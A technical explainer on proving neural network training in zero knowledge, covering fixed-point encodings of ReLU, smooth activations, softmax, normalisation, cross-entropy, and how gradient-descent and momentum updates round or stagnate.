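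For a whole layer, the verifier has to check that the bits are all 0 or 1, reproduce Z and dA, and give the claimed A and dZ. Sun and colleagues combine these conditions into a single sumcheck, multiplying each by a different random weight. If the verifier added the errors without weights, an error of 1 in one condition could cancel an error of −1 in another. With random weights from a large field, this almost never happens.

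With Sun and colleagues' scale factor of 2¹⁶ and 32-bit numbers after rescaling, each pre-activation takes 48 bits and its gradient another 48. For a layer of 1,024 neurons and a batch of 64 examples, the prover commits to about 6.3 million bits. These bits allow ReLU to be computed exactly at the chosen precision.

### Proving many layers and steps together

A conventional sumcheck proof of a layered computation works backwards from the output, reducing a claim about each layer's output to a claim about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. In training, this chain is very long because it runs through every layer of every training step.

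In zkReLU, the prover commits to bits that determine Z, A, dA and dZ at every ReLU, and also commits to the weights and their gradients. The verifier can therefore check each layer's products separately and in any order, without first working through the later layers. Sun and colleagues use this to stack similar products from different layers and training steps and prove them together.

For example, suppose one layer contains the product 2 × 3 = 6 and another contains 4 × 5 = 20. The verifier draws a random number, say 3, and weights the products by 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The correct weighted sum is −2 × 6 + 3 × 20 = 48. If the prover claimed 7 and 19 instead, the plain sum would still be 26, but the weighted sum would be 43.

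For matrices, the stack adds another set of variables, which select the layer and the step. Sumcheck deals with these variables first and reduces the whole stack to a claim about a single matrix product. Stacking N products adds only log₂ N rounds, so the 8,192 products from eight layers over 1,024 steps need 13 extra rounds. The size of a commitment in this system grows with the square root of the amount of data, so one commitment to N matrices is about √N times smaller than N separate ones combined.

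The stacks for different operations don't always contain the same matrices. The forward pass uses the weights of every layer, but the products for dA use only the weights from the second layer up, because the first layer's input is the data, which isn't trained and needs no gradient. Sun and colleagues add a sumcheck that maps both stacks to the same committed weights, using a public list of where each matrix goes.

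Stacking works best for operations of the same type and similar size. Convolutions and matrix products use different sumchecks, and small matrices stacked with a large one must be padded with zeros. Training steps must still run in order, and the prover has to keep the values from every step in the stack. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the proving time per step stopped falling once they stacked 16 steps, which they attribute to the GPU's limited memory.

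### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The prover can often compute the derivatives of these functions from values established in the forward pass. In the table, x is the input and y is the output.

| Function | Derivative | Values needed |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 − y² | y |
| Sigmoid | y(1 − y) | y |
| SiLU, y = xs, where s is the sigmoid of x | s + y(1 − s) | s and y |
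| GELU, y = ½x(1 + t), where t = tanh(0.798(x + 0.0447x³)) | ½(1 + t) + 0.399x(1 − t²)(1 + 0.134x²) | x and t |

The GELU formula is the common tanh approximation. *Felid* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning language models on encrypted data. The method stores the tanh value t during the forward pass, then evaluates the derivative as a polynomial in x and t. A proof could do the same, with one lookup for t. The derivative would then need four multiplications of private values, along with their rescalings.

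Alternatively, the prover can look up the derivative directly. Liao and colleagues use one table for the activation and another for its derivative. Their models use SwiGLU, which applies SiLU to one set of values and multiplies the result by another set. Before each lookup, the prover rescales the input to fit the table. At S = 256, for example, an input of 1 is stored as 256. The activation table pairs it with 187, which represents about 0.73, and the derivative table pairs it with 237, which represents about 0.93.

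The lookups for the activation's output and derivative must use the same rescaled input, or a prover could choose a derivative that doesn't match the activation. A single table with columns for the input, output and derivative would prevent this and save a lookup.

The derivative table can't be indexed by the output alone, because SiLU and GELU fall slightly below zero before they rise. SiLU is about −0.19 at both x = −0.5 and x = −2.5, but its slope is 0.26 at the first and −0.10 at the second. A prover who could choose either slope could reverse the sign of a gradient.

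The verifier must also ensure that the table itself is correct. Liang and colleagues have the verifier recompute the public activation tables instead of accepting the prover's values. They prove only the forward pass, but a derivative table needs the same precaution because an error in it would affect every gradient that uses it.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that a lookup argument needs more resources as the number of lookups and the size of the table grow. Designers therefore try to keep tables small. *NanoZK* covers GELU from −6 to 6 with 2,048 entries and reports that fewer than one in ten million inputs fell outside this range. This figure comes from a trained GPT-2, and the range of inputs could be different during training, while the weights are changing. A training proof therefore needs a rule for inputs outside the table. For GELU, a natural rule is to set the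 derivative to 0 below the range and 1 above it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* interpolates between the entries of its GELU table, as it does for reciprocal square roots.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state h, which it updates with the same weights at every position. A typical update is hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁W + xₜU + b), where xₜ is the current item. Training such a network requires backpropagation through time, which propagates the gradient backwards through all the positions.

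*Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) gives the recursion, in which the gradient for hₜ has two parts, one from the output at position t and one from hₜ₊₁. To compute the second part, the prover multiplies the gradient for hₜ₊₁ by the tanh derivative, 1 − hₜ₊₁², and then by Wᵀ. The hidden states are already in the witness, so this step needs no new lookup. At a scale of S = 256, a hidden state of 0.5 is stored as 128. The derivative is then 65,536 − 128² = 49,152, which represents 0.75 at a scale of S² = 65,536.

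*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies sumcheck to backpropagation through time and uses lookups for tanh and softmax. It covers the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates of a 12-million-parameter network that processes text one character at a time.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that the weight gradient is a sum over positions because every position uses the same weights. This sum fits sumcheck well. If the prover stacks the previous hidden states as the rows of a matrix H, and the gradients with respect to the tanh inputs as the rows of D, the weight gradient for the whole sequence is the single matrix product HᵀD. The hidden-state gradients still depend on one another, so the proof must also check the recursion at every position.

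Computing the derivative from a rounded output loses precision where tanh flattens out. At S = 256, the tanh of any input above about 3.47 rounds to 1, so 1 − h² is zero and no gradient gets through. The true derivative at 3.5 is 0.0036, which a derivative table would round to one unit. A larger scale factor raises this cut-off but doesn't remove it.

Long sequences make rounding worse because the gradient is multiplied by another factor at each position. If each factor is 0.4, a gradient of 1 rounds to zero after 13 positions, even at S = 2¹⁶. If the factors are larger than 1, the gradient can grow until it no longer fits in the allowed range. This produces infinities or invalid numbers in floating-point training, but in a proof the value fails its range check, so even an honest prover can't complete the proof unless the training procedure limits gradient size.

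### Polynomial substitutes and virtual machines

Sun and colleagues report that early work on verifiable training avoided these difficulties by replacing ReLU with either the square function or polynomial approximations. The square function suits a finite field well because its output, x², and its derivative, 2x, can be computed without sign bits or tables.

However, squaring makes large values much larger. An input of 8 becomes 64, and squaring again gives 4,096 unless the weights in between shrink it. The derivative also grows with the input, while ReLU's never exceeds 1. Squaring discards the sign too, so inputs of −3 and 3 give the same output. Sun and colleagues question how well such models work, since they differ from standard networks, but don't compare the accuracy of the two.

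A polynomial that approximates a standard activation changes the network less. *NanoZK* compares its GELU table with a polynomial of degree 7, which takes seven multiplications per value instead of one lookup. For training, the designer must also decide which derivative to use. The polynomial's derivative matches the forward pass, but it may be a less accurate approximation than the polynomial itself, because two curves can be close in height and still have different slopes. The polynomial can also grow quickly outside the fitted range.

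Polynomials make more sense for training on encrypted data, as in the fine-tuning in *Felid*, because the computer doing the training can't read the values' signs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover knows all the values and can supply each one's sign bit as part of the witness.

Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, avoid custom constraints in another way. They write backpropagation as an ordinary Rust program with fixed-point numbers and run it inside a virtual machine that produces proofs of the program's execution, so comparisons and derivatives are normal code. The drawback is that a single multiplication in the network can take several machine instructions, and the proof has to cover each one.

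### Rounding and the straight-through convention

The forward pass in a proof includes rounding, which makes it a step function. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. If the backward pass used this exact derivative, almost every gradient would be zero and the network wouldn't learn.

For example, 0.3 is stored as 77 at S = 256, so multiplying a weight of 384 units by it gives 384 × 77 / 256 = 115.5, which rounds up to 116. Raising the weight by one unit leaves the result at 116, while lowering it by one unit gives 115. The measured slope is therefore either 0 or 1, although training needs a slope of about 0.3.

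Training systems solve this by treating the derivative of rounding as 1, which is called the straight-through convention. They still round gradients in the backward pass, but only to return them to the working scale. Sun and colleagues' formula for ReLU follows this convention. It masks dA, divides it by S and rounds the result, with no factor for the rounding of Z. Derivative tables for GELU and SiLU also follow the convention, since they list the slopes of the smooth function rather than those of the step function in the activation table.

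A proof of training shows that the prover followed the agreed backward formulas, but not that they give the derivative of the function computed in the forward pass. If the agreed derivative table contained a mistake, an honest prover could still produce a valid proof of the faulty training run.

Reasonable derivative formulas can also give different gradients. For tanh with an input of 3.5 and S = 256, computing 1 − h² gives zero, while a derivative table gives one unit. Both are acceptable approximations, but they can lead to different final weights. The public description of the training procedure must therefore specify the derivative formulas, the tables, the ReLU mask at zero and the rounding rule, so that the prover can't choose them during the run.

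## How are softmax, normalisation and the loss proved?

The backward pass starts from the gradient of the loss at the network's output. For square loss, this gradient is a subtraction. Most classifiers and language models use a loss that requires softmax, which divides by a sum computed from private data. Transformers also use softmax in every attention layer and divide by a private square root in every normalisation layer.

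### Square loss

The two-layer example used the square loss, whose gradient is Z − Y. Before rescaling, the output Z has scale S², so the prover multiplies the encoded target by S before subtracting it. With Z = 0.5, Y = 1 and S = 256, the gradient is 32,768 − 65,536 = −32,768, which rescales to −128 units.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that two earlier systems, Kaizen and one by Sun and colleagues, did not implement softmax. They give mean squared error as an example of what such systems use instead. Mean squared error is appealing because a network of linear layers and ReLU then needs no exponential and no division by a private value.

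Square loss suits numerical predictions, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use it for a model that predicts film ratings. It is less suited to classification, where the targets are usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An output of 3 for the correct class then has a gradient of 2, so training pushes the output down even though the prediction was right.

It is unclear which loss Kaizen proves. The abstract of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* specifies mini-batch gradient descent but not the loss. The remark by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggests square loss, but it refers to the preprint. The published version cites a paper on "pseudo-softmax", a substitute for softmax that takes less computation, so Kaizen may prove some form of softmax, but the citation alone doesn't establish this. Kaizen's proving times are therefore weak evidence of how long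 it would take to prove training with ordinary softmax.

### Cross-entropy

Softmax turns a network's outputs, called logits, into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_c, where c is the correct class. Substituting the formula for p_c gives

L = ln(Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) − z_c.

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. The second term adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If p is (1/3, 2/3) and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−2/3, 2/3).

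The gradient p − y contains no logarithm, so a proof of training needs the probabilities but not the loss. The logarithm is needed only if the statement being proved includes the value of the loss, as it does for Liang and colleagues. They add up −ln p over the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model has to predict, and a public mask can leave out the prompt. In training, the same mask would multiply p − y.

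Computing the loss from a rounded probability is risky because a small p can round to zero, which has no logarithm. The second formula for L avoids this. If m is the largest logit and s is the sum of the exponentials after subtracting m from every logit, then L = m + ln s − z_c. For n classes, s lies between 1 and n, so a logarithm table only has to cover that range. Fixed point is precise enough for this use. Liang and colleagues cite fine-tuning results in which the loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99, which is far more than their rounding error.

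With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, and the gradient is still p − y. In their proofs of XGBoost training, Melissaris and colleagues replace the sigmoid and its inverse, the log-odds function, with fixed-point formulas that are accurate between −2 and 2. Test accuracy stayed within 1 percent of ordinary XGBoost. But the sigmoid of 2 is only 0.88, so more confident predictions fall outside the accurate range.

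The proof must also show that the backward pass starts from p − y, or a prover could start it from any gradient. Liao and colleagues fine-tune with cross-entropy. Their protocol includes proofs for the forward and backward passes of every transformer layer, but no stated proof for the step between them, which computes the output probabilities and the loss.

### Softmax in fixed point

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a small example to show how softmax goes wrong in fixed point. The logits are ln ½ and 0, so the exponentials are ½ and 1, their sum is 1.5, and the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the prover stores the exponentials as 500 and 1,000 and their sum as 1,500.

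| Method | Calculation | Result in units | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the stored numbers | 500/1,500 and 1,000/1,500 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.001 |
| Divide the sum by the scale first | 1,500/1,000 rounds to 2, then 500/2 and 1,000/2 | 250 and 500 | ¼ and ½ |
| Multiply the exponentials by the scale again | 500,000/1,500 and 1,000,000/1,500 | 333 and 667 | 0.333 and 0.667 |

The first method fails because the scale factors cancel. The second restores the scale but rounds the sum from 1.5 to 2, which makes both probabilities a quarter too small. The third, the usual way to divide by a private value, keeps the sum exact and rounds only once, at the end.

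The exponentials can also be too large. A logit of 30 has an exponential of about 10 trillion, before any scaling. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prover subtracts the largest logit. Every exponential then lies between 0 and 1, and the largest is exactly 1, so the denominator can't be zero.

To prove that c is the larger of a and b, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use three conditions:

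- (c − a)(c − b) = 0
- c − a is in the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1
- c − b is in the same range

A number c is the larger of a and b if (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and neither c − a nor c − b is negative. The first condition ensures that c is one of the two numbers, and the others ensure that it isn't the smaller one. For a = 3 and b = 7, c = 3 fails because c − b is −4, and c = 9 fails because the product is 12. Comparing numbers pair by pair extends this to a whole list, so a classifier with 102 classes needs 101 comparisons and 202 range checks.

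The product condition is needed because the shift affects rounding in fixed point, even though any shift gives the same probabilities in exact arithmetic. Without the condition, a prover could choose a c that is 10 above the largest logit. At a scale of 1,000, the largest exponential would then be e⁻¹⁰, or 0.045 of a unit, so every exponential would round to zero. Smaller shifts would let the prover choose between slightly different roundings.

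When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues removed their softmax optimisations, training failed because intermediate values left the range that the proof could represent. They removed the optimisations together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one. The failure probably came from no longer subtracting the maximum, because that step limits the range.

Even correctly rounded probabilities may not add up to 1. If 1,000 units represent a probability of 1, three equal logits give 333 units each, or 999 in total. If the first class is correct, the gradient is (−667, 333, 333), which adds up to −1 unit instead of zero. The constraints must allow for this, because an honest prover would fail a check that the probabilities add up to exactly 1,000 units.

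### Tables for exponentials

After the shift, softmax only needs exponentials of zero and negative numbers, but a table with one row for every possible input could still be very large. *NanoZK* stores 1,024 points between −8 and 0 and interpolates between them, with an estimated error of at most 0.000025. It then looks up the reciprocal of the sum and multiplies each exponential by it. For GPT-2, replacing the ordinary softmax with this version changed the average loss per token by less than 0.0001. This tested inference, so it doesn't show how the errors would affect training.

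*NanoZK* treats every input below −8 as −8, so the exponentials of these inputs are all about 0.0003. The resulting error is small for short lists, and *NanoZK* takes the maximum over at most 256 inputs. The same rule would fail for the output layer of a language model. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, and if all but one were below −8, their exponentials would add up to about 17. The remaining token would get a probability below 6 percent when it should get nearly 100 percent. For a large vocabulary, the exponential table should map inputs below its range to zero.

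Wang uses the identity eˣ = 2^(x log₂ e) to split the exponential into a whole power of 2 and a fractional one. For example, e⁻³ is 2^(−4.328), or 2⁻⁵ × 2^0.672. The table gives 2^0.672 ≈ 1.593, and dividing by 32 gives 0.0498. The table only needs to cover exponents from 0 to 1, however negative the original input is. Wang also pads short lists with large negative numbers, whose probabilities are then zero.

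Liang et al. and Liao et al. split the input into digits, look up the exponential of each and multiply the results. For example, e^(−2.345) is e⁻² × e^(−0.345), or 0.1353 × 0.7082 = 0.0958. One table of 10 rows and another of 1,000 can replace a table of 10,000. Liao et al. use five digits and five tables of 65,536 rows each, which can cover 80-bit inputs. Liang et al. skip the lookups for the lowest digits, which are too small to affect the rounded result and need only a range check.

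Liao and colleagues also avoid the final division by subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exponentials from each logit. The exponentials of the shifted logits are then the probabilities. In the example with logits ln ½ and 0, the amount subtracted is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The shifted logits are about −1.099 and −0.405, and their exponentials are 1/3 and 2/3.

Their softmax proof shows that the digits reproduce the shifted input, that each digit's exponential is in its table, and that the product of the exponentials is the claimed probability. It doesn't show that the shift is correct. A prover who used ln 3 in the example would halve both probabilities and still pass all three checks. The proof also needs to check that each row of probabilities adds up to 1, within the possible rounding error.

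Liao and colleagues use three lookups per value for SwiGLU and its derivative, one in the function's table and two to check the rescaling of the input.

### Softmax inside attention

Attention lets each token in a sequence use information from the others. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns each row of scores into probabilities with softmax, and uses these as weights to average the rows of a matrix of values V. The scores come from two other matrices, the queries Q and the keys K, whose rows have h entries.

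At the output of a classifier, softmax and cross-entropy combine into the gradient p − y. Attention has no cross-entropy after its softmax, so the prover needs the derivative of softmax itself. Changing score j affects every probability in its row. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to score j is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. The chain rule then gives the backward pass in the table, where T is the matrix of scores, P the probabilities and O the output.

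| Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|
| O = PV | dV = PᵀdO and dP = dOVᵀ |
| P = softmax(T), row by row | dT = P ⊙ (dP − c), where c is the row's sum of P ⊙ dP |
| T = QKᵀ/√h | dQ = dTK/√h and dK = dTᵀQ/√h |

Suppose a row of P is (1/3, 2/3) and the same row of dP is (3, 0). Then c is 1, and the gradient for the scores is (1/3 × 2, 2/3 × (−1)) = (2/3, −2/3). At a scale of 1,000, the prover computes c = 999 and rescales the two products to 666 and −666.

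The backward pass needs no new exponentials or private divisions. The prover supplies dP, c, dT and the remainders from rescaling, and reuses the P that it committed to in the forward pass. Because O = PV, c can also be computed as the row's sum of O ⊙ dO, which has one term for each of the h columns instead of one for each token. With 512 tokens and h = 64, this takes 64 multiplications per row instead of 512. The two methods can round differently, so the training procedure must specify which one to use.

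The main difficulty is the number of scores. For a sequence of 512 tokens, a layer with 32 attention heads (parallel copies of this computation) has 32 × 512 × 512 scores, or about 8.4 million. Liang and colleagues prove only the forward pass, and softmax takes 56 to 64 percent of their proving time in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backward pass would add two more matrices, dP and dT, each with as many entries as there are scores.

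Liao and colleagues apply LoRA only to the weights that produce V. The gradient for V requires P but not the derivative of softmax, so formulas without that derivative, like the ones they print, are enough for V within a single layer. But a layer's input also determines its queries and keys, so the full gradient for earlier layers must also pass through the softmax. A proof of the printed formulas alone would not cover the gradient through the softmax.

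### Normalisation

Normalisation layers keep the size of activations stable. RMSNorm divides each row x by its root mean square r. LayerNorm subtracts the row's mean μ and then divides by its standard deviation σ. Both multiply the result n by trained weights γ, and LayerNorm also adds a trained offset β. In the table, g is γ ⊙ dy, where dy is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

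| Layer | Forward pass | Gradient for the input x |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | n = x/r, y = γ ⊙ n | (g − n · mean(g ⊙ n))/r |
| LayerNorm | n = (x − μ)/σ, y = γ ⊙ n + β | (g − mean(g) − n · mean(g ⊙ n))/σ |

The extra terms arise because each input also changes r, or μ and σ. For RMSNorm with x = (1, 7), the mean square is 25, so r is 5 and n is (0.2, 1.4). If γ is 1 everywhere and dy is (1, 0), the mean of g ⊙ n is 0.1, and the gradient is (0.98/5, −0.14/5) = (0.196, −0.028). The gradient for γ is dy ⊙ n, summed over all rows.

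In the forward pass, Liang and colleagues use a sumcheck to prove each row's sum of squares. The prover then rescales the sum to fit a table and looks up its reciprocal square root. Each row needs only one such lookup, whatever its length, and another sumcheck proves that the row was multiplied by the result. LayerNorm's mean adds little work because it requires no multiplication of private values.

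A training proof can reuse n and the reciprocal of r in the backward pass. The only new values the prover needs are the mean of g ⊙ n, the products and their remainders, and for LayerNorm the mean of g. When r is small, dividing by it enlarges any rounding error in g. If r is 0.01, an error of one unit in g can become an error of about 100 units in the gradient.

Liao and colleagues include normalisation in their description of the model but give no protocol for proving it. In their backward formulas, it appears only as multiplication by γ. In the RMSNorm example, this would give a gradient of (1, 0) instead of (0.196, −0.028), so the first entry would be about five times too large and the second would wrongly be zero. Their description covers the matrix products, the activation functions and most of the softmax, but because of this gap it doesn't amount to a proof of the standard backward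 pass.

### Batch averages and small probabilities

Training usually averages the loss over the batch, which divides every output gradient by the number of predictions. In a language model, a batch of 64 sequences with 512 predicted tokens each has 32,768 predictions. Entries of p − y have a magnitude of at most 1, which at S = 2¹⁶ is 65,536 units before averaging and 2 units afterwards. Any entry with a magnitude below 0.25 would round to zero.

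The prover can avoid this loss by dividing later. The backward pass is linear in the output gradient, so the prover can run it on p − y and divide the finished weight gradients by 32,768, although the sums then need up to 15 more bits. Liao and colleagues define their loss as a sum over the batch, which removes the division but requires a smaller learning rate.

Probabilities can also be too small to represent. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens initially gives each one a probability of about 1/150,000. At S = 2¹⁶, this is 0.44 of a unit, so every probability rounds to zero. The gradient would still raise the logit of the correct token but would no longer lower the others. Image classifiers have far fewer classes, at most 196 in the fine-tuning experiments of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. At their scale factor of 2¹⁵, a probability of 1/196 is 167 units.

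At S = 2¹⁶, a correct-class probability above about 0.999992 rounds to 1, so the gradient for that class becomes exactly zero.

Using a larger scale factor for only the probabilities and gradients reduces both problems. At 2²⁴, each of the 150,000 tokens would start with a probability of about 112 units. The exponential table can keep its old scale in this case, because equal logits all have an exponential of 1 after the shift. When the logits are unequal, however, a table scale of 2¹⁶ rounds the exponential of any logit more than about 11.8 below the maximum to zero, and no later scaling can recover it.

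## How are gradient descent and momentum proved, and when do small updates vanish?

The constraint for an optimizer update is short, but the update is often smaller than one unit and can round to zero.

### The gradient descent update

Plain gradient descent replaces a weight w with w − ηg, where g is its gradient. Let W, G and H be the encoded versions of w, g and the learning rate η. At S = 2¹⁶, a learning rate of 0.001 becomes H = 66. The product HG has scale S², so the prover multiplies W by S, subtracts HG and rounds once:

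SW − HG + S/2 = SW′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < S.

As in any rounded division, range checks on r and the new weight W′ leave only one valid answer. For example, if W is 32,768 (0.5) and G is 1,000 (about 0.015), the left side is 2,147,450,416, so W′ = 32,767 and r = 32,304.

Because H is public, the constraint is just a sum of private values multiplied by known constants. The verifier can check such an equation directly on Pedersen commitments, so only the range checks need a further proof. A secret learning rate would add a product of two private values for every weight. In Sun and colleagues' system, the verifier can check these updates in any order, as with the matrix products.

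Encoding 0.001 as 66 units makes the learning rate 0.7 percent too large. A power of two avoids this error. With η = 2⁻¹⁰, the prover divides G by 1,024, and the remainder takes 10 bits instead of 16.

### When updates round to zero

If HG is less than half of S, rounding to nearest leaves the weight unchanged. With H = 66, this happens for every gradient of up to 496 units, or about 0.0076. The table compares this with rounding down, which omits the S/2 term from the constraint. All the table's values are in units.

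| Gradient | Exact change in weight | Rounding to nearest | Rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.007 | −1 | −2 |
| 496 | −0.4995 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.001 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| −496 | +0.4995 | 0 | 0 |
| −1,000 | +1.007 | +1 | +1 |

Rounding to nearest causes stagnation. A steady gradient of 0.005 should move a weight by 0.05 over 10,000 steps, but the stored weight never changes. Rounding down biases the updates. Any positive gradient, however small, lowers the weight by at least one unit, while negative gradients as large as −992 units leave it unchanged. The bias reverses if the prover rounds the product ηg down before subtracting it, so the training procedure must specify which quantity to round.

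Researchers knew about stagnation before anyone tried to prove neural network training. In *Training Quantized Nets*, Li, De and colleagues (2017) warned that weights might never leave their starting values under rounding to nearest. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect while fine-tuning a language model at a learning rate of 0.000001. They kept the weights in 32-bit floating point and rounded them to a 16-bit format for each forward and backward pass. After four updates, 98.8 percent of the rounded weights were unchanged in BF16, compared with 90.8 percent in FP16, which has finer spacing.

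Fixed point would do worse in this setting. At the model's median weight of 0.025, the spacing of FP16 is 1/65,536, the same as one unit at S = 2¹⁶. FP16 spacing gets finer for smaller weights, but fixed-point spacing stays the same. A typical update was about 0.000001, or 0.07 of a unit, so a fixed-point run that stored weights only at this scale would leave almost all weights unchanged. In the experiment, the 32-bit weights accumulated small updates until they produced a visible change.

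*SGD Convergence under Stepsize Shrinkage in Low-Precision Training* (Yun, 2025) models the loss of small gradients as a smaller learning rate with added noise. Under this model, training converges more slowly and stops farther from the minimum. The model assumes that some fraction of the gradient always remains, so it doesn't cover a run in which every update rounds to zero.

Rounding that leaves a large share of weights unchanged doesn't always harm training. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training a 410-million-parameter language model with its weights rounded to an 8-bit format after every update. When the run kept its earlier optimizer state, more than 99 percent of weights did not change at each step. Yet after 256 updates, the loss fell from 2.434 to about 2.421, compared with about 2.427 for unrounded 32-bit weights.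 These runs were short and all started from the same nearly trained model. In Shang's earlier experiments with models trained from scratch, rounding to nearest did worse than 32-bit weights.

### Momentum and weight decay

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum, m′ = βm + g, and updates the weight by −ηm′. The decay β is often 0.9. Because 0.9 is 9/10, the prover can use it exactly:

9M + 10G + 5 = 10M′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 10.

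The weight constraint then uses M′ in place of G, so each weight needs two roundings per step. Momentum also reduces stagnation, because a steady gradient builds up to about ten times its size. A steady gradient of 51 units (about 0.0008) is now enough to move the weight.

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero by adding λw to the gradient. If L is the encoded λ, the constraint becomes

9SM + 10SG + 10LW + 5S = 10SM′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 10S.

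At S = 2¹⁶, λ = 0.0001 rounds to L = 7. For a weight of 1, this adds 7 units to the gradient at every step. With no other gradient, the momentum levels off at 66 units, below the 497 needed to move the weight at a learning rate of 0.001. Weight decay alone would not change any weight below about 7.

The proof must also show that each step starts from the previous step's momentum. Otherwise the prover could invent momentum values and steer the weights. One way is to add the momentum to the weight commitments that already link consecutive steps. The first commitment must then contain zero momentum. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* treats the optimizer state as part of the witness, and its constraints fail if the prover skips or reorders an update. Momentum doubles the number of values carried between steps, and Adam's two averages triple it.

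### Where momentum stops shrinking

With no gradient, momentum should shrink by a tenth at each step and approach zero. In fixed point, it can get stuck. If ties round up, 5 units become 4.5 and round back to 5. The stopping point depends on the sign and the rounding rule:

| Rounding rule | Positive momentum stops at | Negative momentum stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, ties up | 5 | −4 |
| Nearest, ties away from zero | 5 | −5 |
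| Nearest, ties to even | 4 | −4 |
| Down | 0 | −9 |
| Toward zero | 0 | 0 |

The encoding of β also affects where the momentum stops shrinking. At S = 2¹⁶, 0.9 rounds to 58,982 units, slightly less than 0.9. A momentum of five units then becomes 4.49997, which rounds to 4, and it stays at 4 after that.

At a learning rate of 0.001, a leftover momentum of 5 units is too small to move the weight. At 0.1, H is 6,554, and H times the momentum is 32,770, just over half of S, so the weight falls by one unit at every step even though its gradient is zero. Over 10,000 steps, it would fall by 0.15. A leftover momentum of −4 units would not move it.

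### Storing weights at a larger scale

The prover can store weights at a larger scale than activations. Suppose F is a weight stored at 2²⁴, while gradients and activations stay at 2¹⁶. The update and the rounded copy W′ for the next forward pass are then

256F − HG + 128 = 256F′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 256

F′ + 128 = 256W′ + q, with 0 ≤ q < 256.

A gradient of 2 units, or about 0.00003, is now enough to change the stored weight. The proof needs two 8-bit range checks on the remainders instead of one 16-bit check, and its commitments must hold larger numbers.

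The rounded copy still changes only when enough small updates have accumulated. In Nazemi and colleagues' experiments, this delay slowed learning even though the 32-bit weights lost almost nothing. The prover can avoid the delay by using F directly in the matrix products, which adds 8 bits to each sum. The earlier dot product of length 1,024 would grow from 49 bits to 57 and still fit in a 64-bit field.

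Rounding to a coarser scale can also produce many ties. *Draw Once* (2026) reports that in nine published models converted from BF16 to an 8-bit format, about 6.2 percent of the weights lay exactly halfway between two 8-bit values. For these weights, an arbitrarily small update can change the rounded copy by a whole step.

### Carrying the remainder

The prover can also save each rounding error and add it to the next update. If e is the error from the previous step, the constraint is

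SW + e − HG = SW′ + e′, with −S/2 ≤ e′ < S/2.

With a steady gradient of 250 units, HG is 16,500, about a quarter of S, so ordinary rounding would discard it at every step. If e starts at zero, it is −16,500 after one step. After the second step the total is −33,000, so the weight falls by one unit and e becomes 32,536. After four steps the total is −66,000, the weight is still one unit below its starting value, and e is −464.

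Carrying the full remainder e into the next step preserves the whole update. This is equivalent to storing weights at a much larger scale, because SW + e is the weight at scale S². The proof already contains the remainder and its range check, so the only addition is a link from each step's remainder to the next, which requires one more committed value per weight.

The same method works for momentum. If the prover carries the remainder, a momentum of 5 units falls to 4 after two steps and eventually reaches zero.

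*ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea in ordinary training. It adds the weights' rounding error to the momentum, because storing a separate error value for every weight would use up the memory the method is meant to save. The exact rule gives the same result as gradient descent with momentum on high-precision weights, but it needs the previous step's error. ECO uses the current error instead, which is usually similar. A proof can keep the previous error, so it doesn't need this approximation.

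In an experiment on language models of six sizes with weights stored in an 8-bit format, rounding to nearest made training diverge at every size when no high-precision copy of the weights was kept. For the 430-million-parameter model, stochastic rounding without that copy gave a loss of 2.838, and adding error carrying reduced it to 2.654. With a high-precision copy, the loss was 2.650.

### Stochastic rounding

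Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two nearest values, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A change of −0.25 units lowers the weight by one unit a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it alone. The constraint replaces S/2 with a random integer ρ between 0 and S − 1:

SW − HG + ρ = SW′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < S.

For the gradient of 250 units, the weight falls if ρ is below 16,500, which happens with probability 25.2 percent. Over 10,000 steps, it falls by about 2,518 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 43. *Variants of SGD for Lipschitz Continuous Loss Functions in Low-Precision Environments* (Metel, 2023) bounds the variance of one such rounding by a quarter of a squared unit. The typical error after n independent roundings is therefore at most √n/2 units, or 50 units here. Rounding to nearest could be wrong by up to n/2 units, or 5,000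 here. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar results for many other algorithms.

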